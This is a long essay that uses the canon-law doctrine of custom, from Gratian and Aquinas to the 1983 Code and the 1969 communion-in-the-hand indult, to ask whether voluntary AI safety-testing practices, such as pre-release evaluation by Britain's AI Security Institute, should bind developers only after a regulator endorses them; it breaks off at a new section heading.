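# Should AI safety-testing practices bind only after a regulator approves them? Canon law's doctrine of custom as a model

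## Canon law, AI safety testing and the question that joins them

Canon law is the body of law by which the Catholic Church governs itself. Under its doctrine of custom, a practice can become law without being enacted if a community follows it for long enough and as an obligation, and if the Church authority with power to legislate approves. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, test new models for dangerous abilities and publish what they find, and several also let outsiders run tests. Most of these practices began without a statute requiring them. Should such practices ever bind a company that would rather drop them, and if so, whose approval should that take?

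Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has typically tested models before their public release, as Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 1 September 2026, the American company Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' finding that no major model had bypassed the institute in this way before. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic's rival OpenAI released the same week. No British law requires this testing, so the case raises the question of whether a developer breaks a rule when it stops following a practice that several developers share.

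It has not broken a legal one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, says that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel anyone to share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. Yet some observers reacted as though Anthropic had done more than change its plans. The Next Web reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent", and people worry about precedents when they think that conduct sets rules. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thought the habit had never been worth much. He wrote that an institute that waits for companies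 to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US officials had tested them, and Anthropic appeared to have agreed, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On 11 October a British newspaper reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). All of this took about six weeks, and no one had to amend a statute because none governed the testing.

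### Custom as a fact and custom as law

The Catholic Church has few legislators, meaning those with the power to make law for a community. The pope legislates for the whole Church, the college of bishops can do so together with him, and a bishop legislates for his own diocese. Lay Catholics have no such power, so it seems odd at first that their habits can become law.

The word "custom" has two senses. The Catholic Encyclopedia's 1908 article *Custom (in Canon Law)* defines custom "as a fact" as the free and frequent repetition of the same kind of act, and custom "as a law" as something that results from that repetition. Suppose the parishes of a diocese have fasted on the eve of a local feast for forty years, and no written law mentions the fast. An observer could establish by counting that they fast, but counting would not show whether a parishioner who eats lunch that day has done anything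 unlawful. The fast is a practice, meaning something a group does repeatedly, whether or not any rule requires it. A practice becomes a binding custom if it gains the force of law without anyone enacting it as a statute.

According to the encyclopedia, only the legislator's consent gives a practice the force of law. The community performs the acts and intends them to create an obligation. A common summary of the doctrine wrongly assigns the intention to create law to the legislator, who only approves the practice.

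According to the same Catholic Encyclopedia article, the people themselves are one of the real sources of a custom's legal force in the state, but not in the Church. The article calls this difference radical. The doctrine looks useful for regulating AI because it requires approval from above, but the article considers that requirement special to the Church.

### How developers test models, and who else tests them

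An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Those relevant here test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several kinds. In automated tests, a model answers sets of questions and software grades the answers. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" testers have hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or get past its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model versus existing tools such as internet search.

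The automated tests take days and the most thorough expert work can take several weeks, which can be hard to fit in before a launch. The results can be quite specific. In April 2026 the institute published its evaluation of an earlier Mythos model, the first to complete a simulated 32-step network attack; it succeeded in three of ten attempts, The Next Web reported. But the institute said in *Early lessons* that the science was still too young for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

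A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve, the first dating from September 2023. In a typical framework, the developer describes a dangerous capability, promises to test whether a model is approaching it, and specifies the protections required if it is. Most frameworks also include conditions under which the developer would hold back a release.

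A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model in the September case, shows how evaluation, framework and card fit together. Anthropic itself set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, judged the results and wrote the report. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. After its evaluations, Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher, and it chose the safeguards for the general-release version with that in mind.

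That is a lot of roles for one interested party, and it is the main reason for outside evaluators, the government institutes or independent organisations that test a developer's model. The best known is AISI, which dates from November 2023. In April, a minister's written answer to Parliament said that it had tested over 30 models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department and is in a less secure position. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

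METR, the group that counted the frameworks, is one of the independent organisations and also tests models, including Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### Habits, pledges and duties

Discussions of "norms" in AI safety often confuse habits, pledges and legal duties. A habit is what developers do. A pledge is a developer's voluntary written promise. A legal duty comes from law, and a public authority can act against a company that ignores it. Giving models to the British institute before release is mostly a habit.

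The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is an example of a pledge. Six American companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments to safety practices. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation, built around independent audits and internal controls. The phrase "morally binding" blurs the categories. The signatories may well feel morally bound, but the phrase leaves open what anyone could do to a company that ignored the accord. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. This is still a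 pledge, though the deadline helps by making it easier to check.

Much of what passes for unwritten custom in this field is written down, though it lacks legal force. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR notes that four more have joined since. Even the practice of giving models to AISI has some written basis, since developers and governments agreed on testing at the 2023 British summit from which the institute emerged.

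The difference matters less in canon law than it might seem, because custom there is "unwritten" only in the sense that no legislator enacted it. Written records can still help prove it. The Catholic Encyclopedia lists the decrees of synods and the testimony of credible witnesses among the proofs, and treats a proof as stronger the closer it comes to a public, official record. By the same reasoning, a safety framework could be good evidence of a testing practice without being law itself. It could not replace the practice, because a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it has only made a pledge.

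The same document can also be a voluntary promise in one jurisdiction and a legal duty in another. Under California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework of this kind.

### The proposal

A legislature, such as Parliament, makes law. A regulator is a public body that applies and enforces rules under powers a legislature has given it. AISI is neither a legislature nor a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten critical gaps.

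In the Church, a bishop both makes law for his diocese and governs it, so when he approves a custom he approves something he could have enacted himself. Regulators seldom have that power. A regulator's endorsement, meaning its formal acceptance of an industry practice, binds companies only as far as a statute allows. Endorsement is therefore a weaker instrument than a bishop's consent, unless a legislature has strengthened it in advance.

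The canonical model suggests that a testing practice shared by developers should become binding only once a regulator endorses it. Before then, the practice would bind nobody, however many companies follow it and for however long. The proposal also assumes that endorsement is enough to make a practice binding, so the legislature need not pass a new statute for each one.

On this view, Anthropic broke no rule in September, because no regulator had endorsed the habit of giving models to AISI. If a British regulator with the right powers had endorsed it in August, Anthropic would have been in breach, and the White House's request would have left the company facing conflicting demands from two governments.

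A legislature could instead order testing outright, as Newton-Rex wants, without waiting for a practice to form. Or the law could let practice bind without a regulator's approval, as courts in some fields do when they hold a business to the usual practices of its trade. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between canonical custom and AI testing, so any inference from one to the other has to rest on its own reasoning, not on a canonist's authority.

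The doctrine has several elements, and each raises a different question about AI testing. The first is a practice, which the greater part of a community must perform through acts that are free, uniform, frequent and public. In the September case, whether Anthropic followed the practice depends on how the practice is described. Anthropic departed from it if the practice is to let the British institute test the model before release, but kept to it if the practice is to let some outside evaluator test the model, because METR tested Mythos 5.1, as the system card reports.

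The community must also have an intention to bind, meaning it follows the practice as an obligation and not as a convenience. This is harder to see from outside. The institute's testers can give a developer useful feedback on its safeguards, and a company that hands over its models to get that feedback has no such intention, even if it does so for every launch.

The practice must also be reasonable and long-standing. A custom opposed to the common good is not reasonable. On duration, the Catholic Encyclopedia reports that most canonists of its day thought ten years enough for a custom on a matter the written law does not cover, and that many wanted forty for one that conflicts with a written law. The oldest safety framework is a little over three years old, which is short of both periods.

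The last element of the doctrine is approval, which takes two forms. Special approval is a legislator's consent to one custom, and the legislator can give it at any time. Standing approval, which canonists call legal consent, is consent given in advance, by general rule, to any custom that meets set conditions. A regulator could in principle copy either form, by endorsing testing practices one at a time or by publishing the conditions under which it will treat any practice as binding.

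## How canon law turns a practice into law

The Church's current rules on custom are in canons (numbered provisions) 23 to 28 of the *Code of Canon Law*. Pope John Paul II issued the code in 1983 for the Latin Church, by far the largest of the churches that make up the Catholic Church. For a custom to become law, a community of the right kind must follow a reasonable practice with the intention of making it law. The legislator must also approve the practice, either by a decision or through a general rule that applies once the practice has lasted thirty years.

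### What the community supplies

Under canon 25, the community must be "capable at least of receiving law". Very few communities in the Church can make law, so requiring that power would leave the doctrine with almost no use. Bunge (2004), in *Normas generales I*, a set of lecture notes for canon law students in Buenos Aires, counts the universal Church, dioceses, religious institutes and parishes as capable. He requires that Church authority created the body as a public legal person with a public purpose. A dozen friends who meet every Friday to pray would not qualify. In a community that qualifies, all the members have to follow the practice, though Bunge means "all" in a moral sense, not a numerical one.

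The community must also follow the practice "with the intention of introducing a law". Bunge compares the repeated conduct to a body and this intention to its soul. The intention is present when people follow the practice because they believe they have to, and on the usual view it is enough if most of them believe this.

This intention must be the community's. The common summary that places it in the legislator misreads the canons, which mention the legislator only as the one who approves (canons 23 and 26). The previous code, in Acta Apostolicae Sedis' *Codex Iuris Canonici* (1917), is even clearer. It required a community keeping a custom on a matter that no written law covered to do so knowingly and *cum animo se obligandi*, "with the intention of binding itself".

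The mistake matters because it turns custom into a slow way of legislating. Bunge describes the community's intention as a tacit request to the legislator, either to change a law that people cannot or will not keep or to regulate something that no norm yet covers. Approval answers that request, and Bunge warns against confusing it with a new law that the legislator models on what people already do. A legislator could make such a law whatever the people intended. By the same logic, if AI developers followed a testing habit only because it was useful to them, a regulator that endorsed it would be writing a new rule and would need the power to do so.

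### Approval by decision and approval by waiting

Canon 23 gives the force of law only to a custom "approved by the legislator according to the norm of the following canons". The legislator need not approve each custom individually. Under canon 26, a custom gains the force of law if the legislator "has specifically approved it" or if the community has legitimately observed it for "thirty continuous and complete years".

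The opening clause of canon 26 lets the legislator specially approve a custom, which removes the thirty-year wait. The thirty-year rule also rests on the legislator's consent. As Bunge explains, the supreme legislator consented in the canons themselves to every custom that would meet their conditions. He calls this an automatic approval. No official has to sign anything or even know that the custom exists.

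Suppose the parishes that fast on the eve of their local feast began in 1990 and regarded the fast as an obligation from the start. The fast became law in 1995 if their bishop approved it that year, or in 2020 if no bishop ever mentioned it. If the parishes dropped it for a few years around 2005, the count would presumably have begun again, since the thirty years must be continuous.

Special approval is quick and leaves a dated decision, but it depends on an official who is willing to decide. Standing approval protects a community from an official who never gets round to its custom, but no document records the day the practice became law. Anyone who relies on standing approval must prove both thirty years of conduct and the state of mind behind that conduct. The Catholic Encyclopedia states that if people cannot sufficiently prove an alleged custom, it does not count as a source of law.

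The canonical period is too long to be practical for AI testing. Even if developers had regarded their safety frameworks as binding from the first day, the frameworks would not receive standing approval until September 2053. A regulator that wanted to copy this route would have to choose a far shorter period, while special approval would need no such adjustment.

### Customs that apply, supplement or contradict the law

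Canonists also sort customs by their relation to the written law. A custom according to the law is a settled way of doing what the law already requires. Canon 26 sets no waiting period for it, and its main use is in interpreting the law. Under canon 27, "Custom is the best interpreter of laws," a maxim that goes back to the Roman jurist Callistratus. Bunge explains that the people who live under a law show how best to apply it through their steady practice. If a statute required AI developers to test for severe risks but didn't specify how, their settled methods could guide how the statute is interpreted without creating any new duty.

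A custom beyond the law covers a matter that the written law does not address. The parish fast is an example, and the habit of giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute would be another if it gained legal force. Bunge values these customs because they fill gaps the legislator left.

Customs contrary to the law let people change a law by not keeping it. Bunge defends them as a way of updating law that no longer serves its purpose, since a community may react to new circumstances before the legislator does. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, the Holy Office, a Vatican department, stated in 1868 that in some regions contrary custom had abrogated the Council of Trent's sixteenth-century decree on clandestine marriages.

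A legislator can protect a law from contrary custom in two ways. The milder is to add a clause that forbids future customs against the law. Thirty years of contrary practice are then not enough to override it, and only a "centenary or immemorial" custom can prevail, meaning one that is at least a hundred years old or older than anyone can remember. Immemorial custom is hard to prove. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, witnesses must have known the practice themselves for at least forty years, have heard from their forebears that people always observed it, and know of nothing to the contrary.

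The stronger defence is to reprobate a custom, which means to condemn it expressly in the law. Canon 24 requires a custom to be reasonable and treats an expressly reprobated custom as unreasonable, so it cannot become law however long people follow it. Bunge notes that this holds even if the custom is sensible in itself, because the legislator's condemnation removes its reasonableness. Canon 1402 of the *Code of Canons of the Eastern Churches*, the separate code for Eastern Catholics, is an example. Church authorities must normally impose penalties through a trial, "every contrary custom being reprobated". If bishops made a habit of skipping required trials, the practice would still be unlawful after two centuries.

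Canon 24 also excludes any custom contrary to divine law. When a practice breaches only human law, explaining why it has not become a custom takes some care. Canon Law Made Easy's *When Does a Custom Have the Force of Law* (2025) discusses priests who refuse communion to people who kneel to receive it, a refusal that a Vatican instruction of 2004 forbids. It concludes that years of repeating an illegal act do not "magically" produce a custom that others must observe. This is right, but illegality cannot be the whole reason, because every custom contrary to the law begins with illegal acts. The stronger reasons are that a priest acting alone is not a community and that it would be hard to call it reasonable to deny people something that universal law guarantees them.

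### Forty years, thirty years and silence

The 1983 rules revise those of 1917, and the 1990 Eastern code has its own version in canons 1506 to 1509. The three texts agree on the outline and on the maxim about interpretation, but they differ on points that anyone borrowing the model would have to settle.

| | 1917 Code | 1983 Code | Eastern Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period | 40 years | 30 years | 30 years |
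| Period where a law forbids future customs | 100 years or immemorial | 100 years or immemorial | 100 years or immemorial |
| Community's intention | Required expressly only for customs beyond the law | Required for every custom | Not mentioned |
| Approval before the period ends | Not spelled out | Specific approval | Consent, "even tacitly" |

The 1917 Code put the most weight on authority. Under its canon 25, custom obtained the force of law solely (*unice*) from the consent of the competent Church superior. The 1983 wording gives the community a role alongside the legislator, as the body that introduces the custom. Under the Eastern code, a custom can obtain the force of law insofar as it reflects the Holy Spirit's work in the Church. Bunge finds this definition much richer than the Latin one, but notes that it leaves out the intention to introduce law.

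In *La consuetudine nella codificazione del 1917*, Feliciani (2007) drew on the Vatican's archives on the drafting of the 1917 Code and found that bishops in several countries opposed the forty-year period. Ten or twenty years had been enough until then. The bishops of the province of Toulouse argued that a law most people had ignored for ten or twenty years would not revive, so a longer period would only multiply sins. They added that news now travelled so easily that a superior had ample time to hear of a practice and condemn it. The archbishop of Olomouc, in Moravia, doubted that forty years suited an age in which people could scarcely observe today the laws made yesterday. The Bavarian bishops objected that civil authorities there recognised customs after ten years and expected the Church to observe them in administering its property.

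Some of the experts advising on the code wanted instead to abolish custom contrary to the law altogether. The Jesuit canonist Franz Xaver Wernz thought certainty was the greatest good in a legal system, and written law is more certain than popular habit. Another adviser, De Lai, feared that without tight limits custom would soon undo the new code. The advisers split evenly on abolition in December 1904, but in 1909 a majority voted to keep custom, and the forty-year period went into the code.

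The drafters of the 1983 Code proposed twenty years, and that figure remained until the last draft of 1982. According to Bunge, it became thirty after a final review by the pope with five cardinals and a few canonists. The number therefore looks like a compromise, and nothing in the doctrine favors it over others. The bishops' arguments of a century ago are much stronger for AI, where testing methods can go out of date within a year or two.

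There is some evidence that few customs become law through standing approval, given the long wait and the other conditions. Almost a century after the 1917 Code, Feliciani found it difficult to name convincing examples of customs in force that canonists agreed on. He thinks that modern codes leave little room for local rules. He also doubts that many Church communities today are cohesive enough, or think about their religious life in legal terms enough, to intend to make law. Examples may also be scarce partly because an approval that no official issues is easy to overlook. Still, a regulator who published conditions for standing approval might wait a long time for a practice to meet them.

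The Eastern rule on tacit consent makes special approval easier to obtain. A Latin legislator must approve the custom "specifically", which seems to require an identifiable act, whereas an Eastern legislator can approve it before the thirty years are up by consenting "even tacitly". This avoids paperwork, but it makes silence risky for the legislator and hard for others to interpret, because a bishop who says nothing about a new practice may be consenting to it or may not have noticed it.

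### Communion in the hand

The best-documented modern case of a practice that spread first and was approved later concerns how Catholics receive communion. In the 1960s, the Latin Church required the minister to place the consecrated bread on the communicant's tongue. This rule had itself begun as a custom. Early Christians took the bread in their hands, and placing it on the tongue became established later, as reverence for the sacrament grew. The Sacred Congregation for Divine Worship, the Vatican department then in charge of worship, recounts this history in its *Instruction on the Manner of Distributing Holy Communion* (1969), known as *Memoriale Domini*.

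By then some communities had returned to the older practice of receiving communion in the hand. The instruction records, in a disapproving tone, that they had not asked for the Holy See's approval. A few bishops' conferences (the national or regional assemblies of bishops) and some individual bishops then asked for permission. Pope Paul VI consulted all the bishops of the Latin Church, and their replies had arrived by 12 March 1969. On the main question, whether to pay attention to the desire for communion in the hand alongside the traditional manner, 597 answered yes, 315 yes with reservations and 1,233 no, with 20 invalid votes. Majorities also rejected a trial in small communities and doubted that the faithful would welcome the change.

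The pope kept the rule. The instruction, dated 29 May 1969, "emphatically urges" bishops, priests and laity to obey it, but makes an exception for places where the contrary usage already "prevails". There the bishops' conference was to weigh the circumstances and decide by secret ballot, with a two-thirds majority. It then had to send its decision and a detailed account of its reasons to Rome for confirmation, and the Holy See would examine each case.

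A companion letter of the same date, the Sacred Congregation for Divine Worship's *En reponse a la demande* (1969), set out the terms for a conference whose request succeeded. Each bishop in its territory could decide whether to authorise the new manner in his diocese, subject to seven norms. Priests could not impose the practice on anyone who preferred to receive on the tongue. Bishops were to introduce it gradually, beginning with small, well-prepared groups, and to teach people what it meant beforehand. The norms also covered crumbs and clean hands. A bishop who allowed the practice was asked to report to Rome after six months.

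Other conferences took up the exception much later. Argentina's bishops secured the necessary votes on 26 April 1996, nearly twenty-seven years after the instruction, according to InfoCatólica, a Catholic website. A critic writing there maintains that the 1969 legislation is still in force, that the prohibition remains the rule, and that the permission covers only places where the practice already existed.

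This case fits canons 23 to 28 only partly. The 1917 Code was in force, and the practice was far short of the forty years it required, so standing approval was impossible. Only a decision by a higher authority could make the practice lawful, and in that respect the case resembles special approval. But Rome granted an indult, which is a permission to depart from a general law, rather than declaring that a custom had become law. No one had to receive communion in the hand, and the first of the seven norms protected those who did not want to. A regulator who followed this precedent exactly would allow a testing practice without requiring it, which falls short of what the proposal to make endorsed practices binding needs.

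The case is more useful as an example of how an authority can approve a practice without accepting it wholesale. Rome attached conditions, left the final decision to the local bishop and asked for evidence of the results. A regulator could endorse AI evaluations in the same way, for instance by accepting a test that developers already run while requiring them to report how it performed.

### Who benefited from approval

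Under the instruction's exception, a conference had to show that a contrary usage already existed in its territory. On the strict reading, it could not even ask for permission if every community there had obeyed the rule. Communities that had broken the rule therefore made it possible to relax it. The permission covered the conference's whole territory, so any bishop there could introduce the practice, even if his diocese had always complied.

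This created an awkward incentive, because anyone who wanted a change and had read the instruction could see that starting the practice was more promising than petitioning and waiting. The incentive could only have affected later communities, since the first ones began before the exception existed. Nothing in the instruction or the letter shows that anyone acted on it.

Rome's options in 1969 were poor, however. Enforcing the rule everywhere would have meant confronting communities where the practice had taken hold, and some of their own bishops. Ignoring the breach would have left in place a law that whole regions did not keep, the situation the bishops of Toulouse had warned about. A conditional permission at least gave Rome some control over how people carried out the practice. The instruction presents the arrangement as help for the bishops' conferences in a task that is "often difficult".

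Older doctrine contained a partial safeguard. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, a custom that gains force by lapse of time must have begun in good faith, or at least in ignorance of the law against it, so people who knowingly broke a law could not make their practice lawful just by continuing it long enough. But there was an exception for connivance. If the legislator knew that a contrary custom was forming and could easily have opposed it but did not, good faith was unnecessary, and silence counted as a tacit repeal of the law. The safeguard therefore works only if the authority objects early and openly. Rome had objected by May 1969, but in the same document it offered a way around the objection.

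AI testing differs in that, where no statute requires a test, a developer that skips it breaks no law, so there is no disobedience to reward. But developers may still have an incentive to loosen their tests before an endorsement, because a regulator that endorses whatever most of them do lets them set the standard. Suppose that after September 2026 other companies had followed Anthropic in releasing models without first giving them to the British institute, while still letting some independent organisation test them. A regulator endorsing the shared practice a year later would have endorsed the looser one. The regulator could remove much of this incentive by announcing that it will assess the practice as it stood on a date before the announcement, so that no company gains by cutting back its tests while an endorsement is under discussion.

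## Why canon law requires the legislator's consent, and who disagrees

Canonists require the legislator's approval because they believe that making law takes jurisdiction, meaning authority to govern others. The Catholic Encyclopedia places all spiritual jurisdiction in the hierarchy and says the faithful have no power to legislate, "either by Divine right or canonical statute". Some customs nevertheless become law, so their force must come from someone who does have that power. The encyclopedia concludes that the hierarchy's consent is the sole "efficient cause" of a binding custom, a scholastic term for what brings something about. On this view, the people's practice supplies only the material that the hierarchy's consent turns into law.

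The argument shows that a practice cannot become law without consent, but not that consent alone is enough to make a custom. If a bishop orders a fast that nobody keeps, he has made a law, but nobody would call it a custom, so the practice must contribute something. The premise about power is also theological. Onclin explains in *La noción de ley canónica* (1966) that peoples may choose how their states are governed, whereas Christ fixed the Church's form of government and entrusted it to the pastors. Someone who doubts this has no reason to accept the conclusion, and reaching the same conclusion for a state requires a different premise.

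### Gratian and the fast that nobody kept

Medieval lawyers were less sure that a law's authority came only from the legislator. In *The Treatise on Laws*, the opening part of the collection of Church law he compiled around 1140, Gratian wrote that laws are instituted when they are promulgated and confirmed when the people who live under them approve them by their practice. His example was a decree that his contemporaries attributed to Telesphorus, a second-century pope. It required the clergy to give up meat and delicacies for the seven full weeks before Easter. The clergy never adopted the fast, and Gratian held that those who ignored the decree committed no offence.

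Gratian's word "confirmed" can be read in two ways. If he meant that a law does not fully bind until people accept it, then people can block even a pope's law by not following it. If he meant only that practice strengthens a law that already binds, modern canonists would not disagree. He added that the fasting decrees, his own example, were perhaps exhortations and not commands, and elsewhere he wrote that custom yields to law. Carlyle and Carlyle (1950), in *A History of Mediæval Political Theory in the West*, suggest that these statements may be consistent if the people could decline a new law but could not repeal one they had already accepted. The fast fits that suggestion, but the Carlyles conclude that Gratian wavered.

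The 1917 Code kept his words about promulgation but left out those about practice, as Onclin points out. Some early commentators thought a canon needed the people's ratification. Onclin attributes this view to the period, when most secular law was customary, and sides with the majority who rejected it.

Rufinus, a twelfth-century commentator on Gratian, held that practice could repeal a canon only with the pope's consent. He compared this with Roman law, where the people had transferred all their power to the emperor and so could not make or repeal laws without him. Stephen of Tournai, another commentator of that century, held that a people with the power to make laws repeals one by knowingly acting against it, since it can declare its will by conduct as well as by vote. According to Carlyle and Carlyle, Stephen left open whether the people of his own time had that power. The real disagreement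 was therefore about who was entitled to legislate, and the two could have agreed entirely about custom.

### Whether the ruler has to know

In the early thirteenth century, Johannes Teutonicus compiled the gloss, a commentary that lawyers copied around Gratian's text. In it he asked how the people could cancel a canon when they could not make one. He answered that they needed the pope's express consent, though he reported that some thought the pope's knowledge was enough. Bartholomew of Brescia, who revised the gloss a generation later, disagreed with both views. He believed that a reasonable and long-standing custom cancels a law even if the ruler has never heard of it, and noted that a ruler would find it hard to know all the customs people observe.

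Between the two versions, Pope Gregory IX published the Decretals, the official collection of 1234. Bartholomew cited as his authority a ruling in it called *Cum tanto*, after its opening words. Gregory had reworked a rule of the emperor Constantine, who granted that long custom has considerable authority but denied that it could overcome reason or written law. Gregory kept the statement about custom's authority but ruled that custom cannot prejudice positive law (law laid down by a human authority) unless it is reasonable and has lasted for the lawful period. A custom that meets both conditions therefore overrides the written law. The ruling does not mention the pope's consent or his knowledge.

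Carlyle and Carlyle think this left custom supreme over positive law, and that the Church thereby agreed with those Roman lawyers who based all positive law on the people's practice. Later canonists read the same words as the pope's standing approval of any custom that met the conditions. Their reading seems better, because a pope set those conditions and a later pope could lengthen the required period or add new ones, which would be strange if custom were supreme. But the Carlyles are right that, in an ordinary case, a local practice could displace a papal law without the pope knowing about it.

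*Cum tanto* left the required period unspecified, and some canonists wanted a hundred years before a custom could set aside a canon from the highest authority. Nicholas de Tudeschis, a leading canonist of the fifteenth century, thought that nobody below the pope could ever set aside a papal canon. *What is the Place of Custom in English Canon Law?*, the report of a working party convened by the judge Rupert Bursell, collects these opinions and quotes the legal historian F. W. Maitland. Maitland noted that a custom had to be reasonable, and that the men who judged this were "professionally convinced of the reasonableness of the rule" it departed from. A custom could thus escape the legislator's notice and still need an official's approval once somebody challenged it. But according to the historian Richard Helmholz, whom the report also quotes, the medieval courts tolerated many local customs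 that qualified or even contradicted a papal ruling.

### Aquinas on free and subject peoples

A few decades after *Cum tanto*, Thomas Aquinas argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that custom can have the force of law (*Question 97. Change in laws*, article 3, in New Advent's English translation).

He begins by saying that all law comes from the reason and will of the lawgiver. People make their reason and will known by what they do as well as by what they say, since a person who does something apparently thinks it good. Speech can change or explain a law, and so can deeds, particularly when people repeat them, because a repeated act "seems to proceed from a deliberate judgment of reason". He concludes that custom has the force of law, abolishes law and interprets law.

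Aquinas starts from the will of the lawgiver and ends with the deeds of the people, but he has not yet shown how the two are connected. He raises this difficulty himself in his third objection, which is that private individuals cannot make laws, although customs grow out of their acts. His reply divides peoples into two kinds.

A free people can make its own laws, though no individual member can. Its consent, expressed through custom, counts "far more" than the authority of its sovereign, who can frame laws only as the people's representative. Because the people are the lawgiver, their custom is a way of legislating without words.

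Aquinas says that when a people cannot make their own laws or abolish those of a higher authority, a prevailing custom can still gain the force of law among them, but only so far as those who legislate for them tolerate it. By tolerating the custom, he says, the legislators seem to approve it.

Two hypothetical towns have the same old statute requiring the market to open at dawn, but in both, traders have opened at noon for fifty years and regard noon as the rule. One town governs itself through an assembly of its citizens, so their custom has replaced the statute just as a vote would have. A lord rules the other town, and the noon opening is law there only because he has tolerated it. If he had objected in the third year, the statute would have stood.

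Aquinas does not say in this article whether the Church is a people with the power to make its own laws. Canonists have treated the faithful as a people without that power. The Catholic Encyclopedia draws the same division less carefully when it contrasts Church and state, since by Aquinas's test the people of an absolute monarchy would be in the same position as the faithful. Aquinas also supports custom by quoting Augustine, who said that the customs of "God's people" are to count as laws. This is a little awkward, because Augustine does not mention, in the words quoted, anyone tolerating those customs.

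Another objection is that the first people to break a law did wrong, and many wrongs cannot make a right. Aquinas answers that human laws fail in some cases, and that departing from a law where it fails is not wrong. When circumstances change and such cases multiply, the custom shows that the law is no longer useful. If the reason for the law still holds, the law overcomes the custom, unless the custom of the country has made the law impossible to keep. He adds that "it is not easy to set aside the custom of a whole people."

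This gives practice a value that does not depend on who holds power. A lord who may owe his subjects no share in making law can still learn from their conduct that a law has stopped working. A reasonable lord would change his mind because of that information, so it would be odd to treat it as something he is free to use or ignore as he likes.

The argument is weakest where it moves from toleration to approval. Aquinas says only that lawmakers who tolerate a custom "seem" to approve it, and medieval lawyers knew of cases where lawmakers tolerated a custom without approving it. Gratian includes a letter, attributed to Pope Gregory the Great, about laypeople who gorged themselves until midnight on a Sunday before the Lenten fast. The writer plainly disapproved but advised leaving them alone, in case interference made them worse. The gloss calls this toleration and distinguishes it from true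 permission. Johannes Teutonicus accordingly held that a custom could prevail over law only if people introduced it with the ruler's knowledge and the ruler did more than tolerate it. For Aquinas's inference to hold, the ruler must at least have known of the custom, been able to stop it and had no reason other than approval for tolerating it.

### What the people contribute

Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit, devoted all of book VII of *On Laws* (1612) to custom. Larrainzar, in *La naturaleza del «derecho consuetudinario» según Francisco Suárez*, shows that Suárez wanted lawyers to understand custom as a fact before they considered it as law. Bauer (2015) writes that customary law always existed in some way as a fact before it had any legal standing. Unlike a statute, a custom can become law only after people have followed it.

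Only a "perfect" community, one complete enough to have a public life of its own, can introduce a custom that makes law, so one person's habits do not count. Whether a custom makes law also depends on what people intend by it, so those who follow a practice only to comply with an existing law create no new one.

Suárez then judges a custom as he would a statute, by asking whether it meets the conditions of a just law. A custom can be morally harmless and still unreasonable, even because it is too good. If a parish kept an all-night vigil every week, for example, its devotion might be admirable, but a bishop could hardly impose the vigil on everyone. Human legislators may not command everything that divine law leaves open, and custom cannot make obligatory what they may not command. Suárez leaves the decision about each custom to prudent judges who know the community.

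Suárez stays close to Aquinas on consent. If a community cannot legislate for itself, its customs need the ruler's consent to become law, but the ruler may give it through a general law as well as in person. Suárez thus treats custom as another way to legislate, with the people as its immediate cause and a legislator needed to complete it.

Twentieth-century canonists who accept the need for approval still disagree about how much the people contribute. Onclin thinks they only provide the occasion for the legislator to express his will. José Maldonado, a Spanish canonist quoted by Larrainzar, gives them a larger role, holding that the community forms the content of the rule and the legislator's acceptance makes it obligatory. Part of the difference comes from the cases they had in mind. Onclin was writing about customs that repeal a law, and people who merely stop obeying contribute little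 content. Maldonado's account is better for customs beyond the law, such as a new fast, where the people decide which day to keep and what to give up.

### Austin and Savigny

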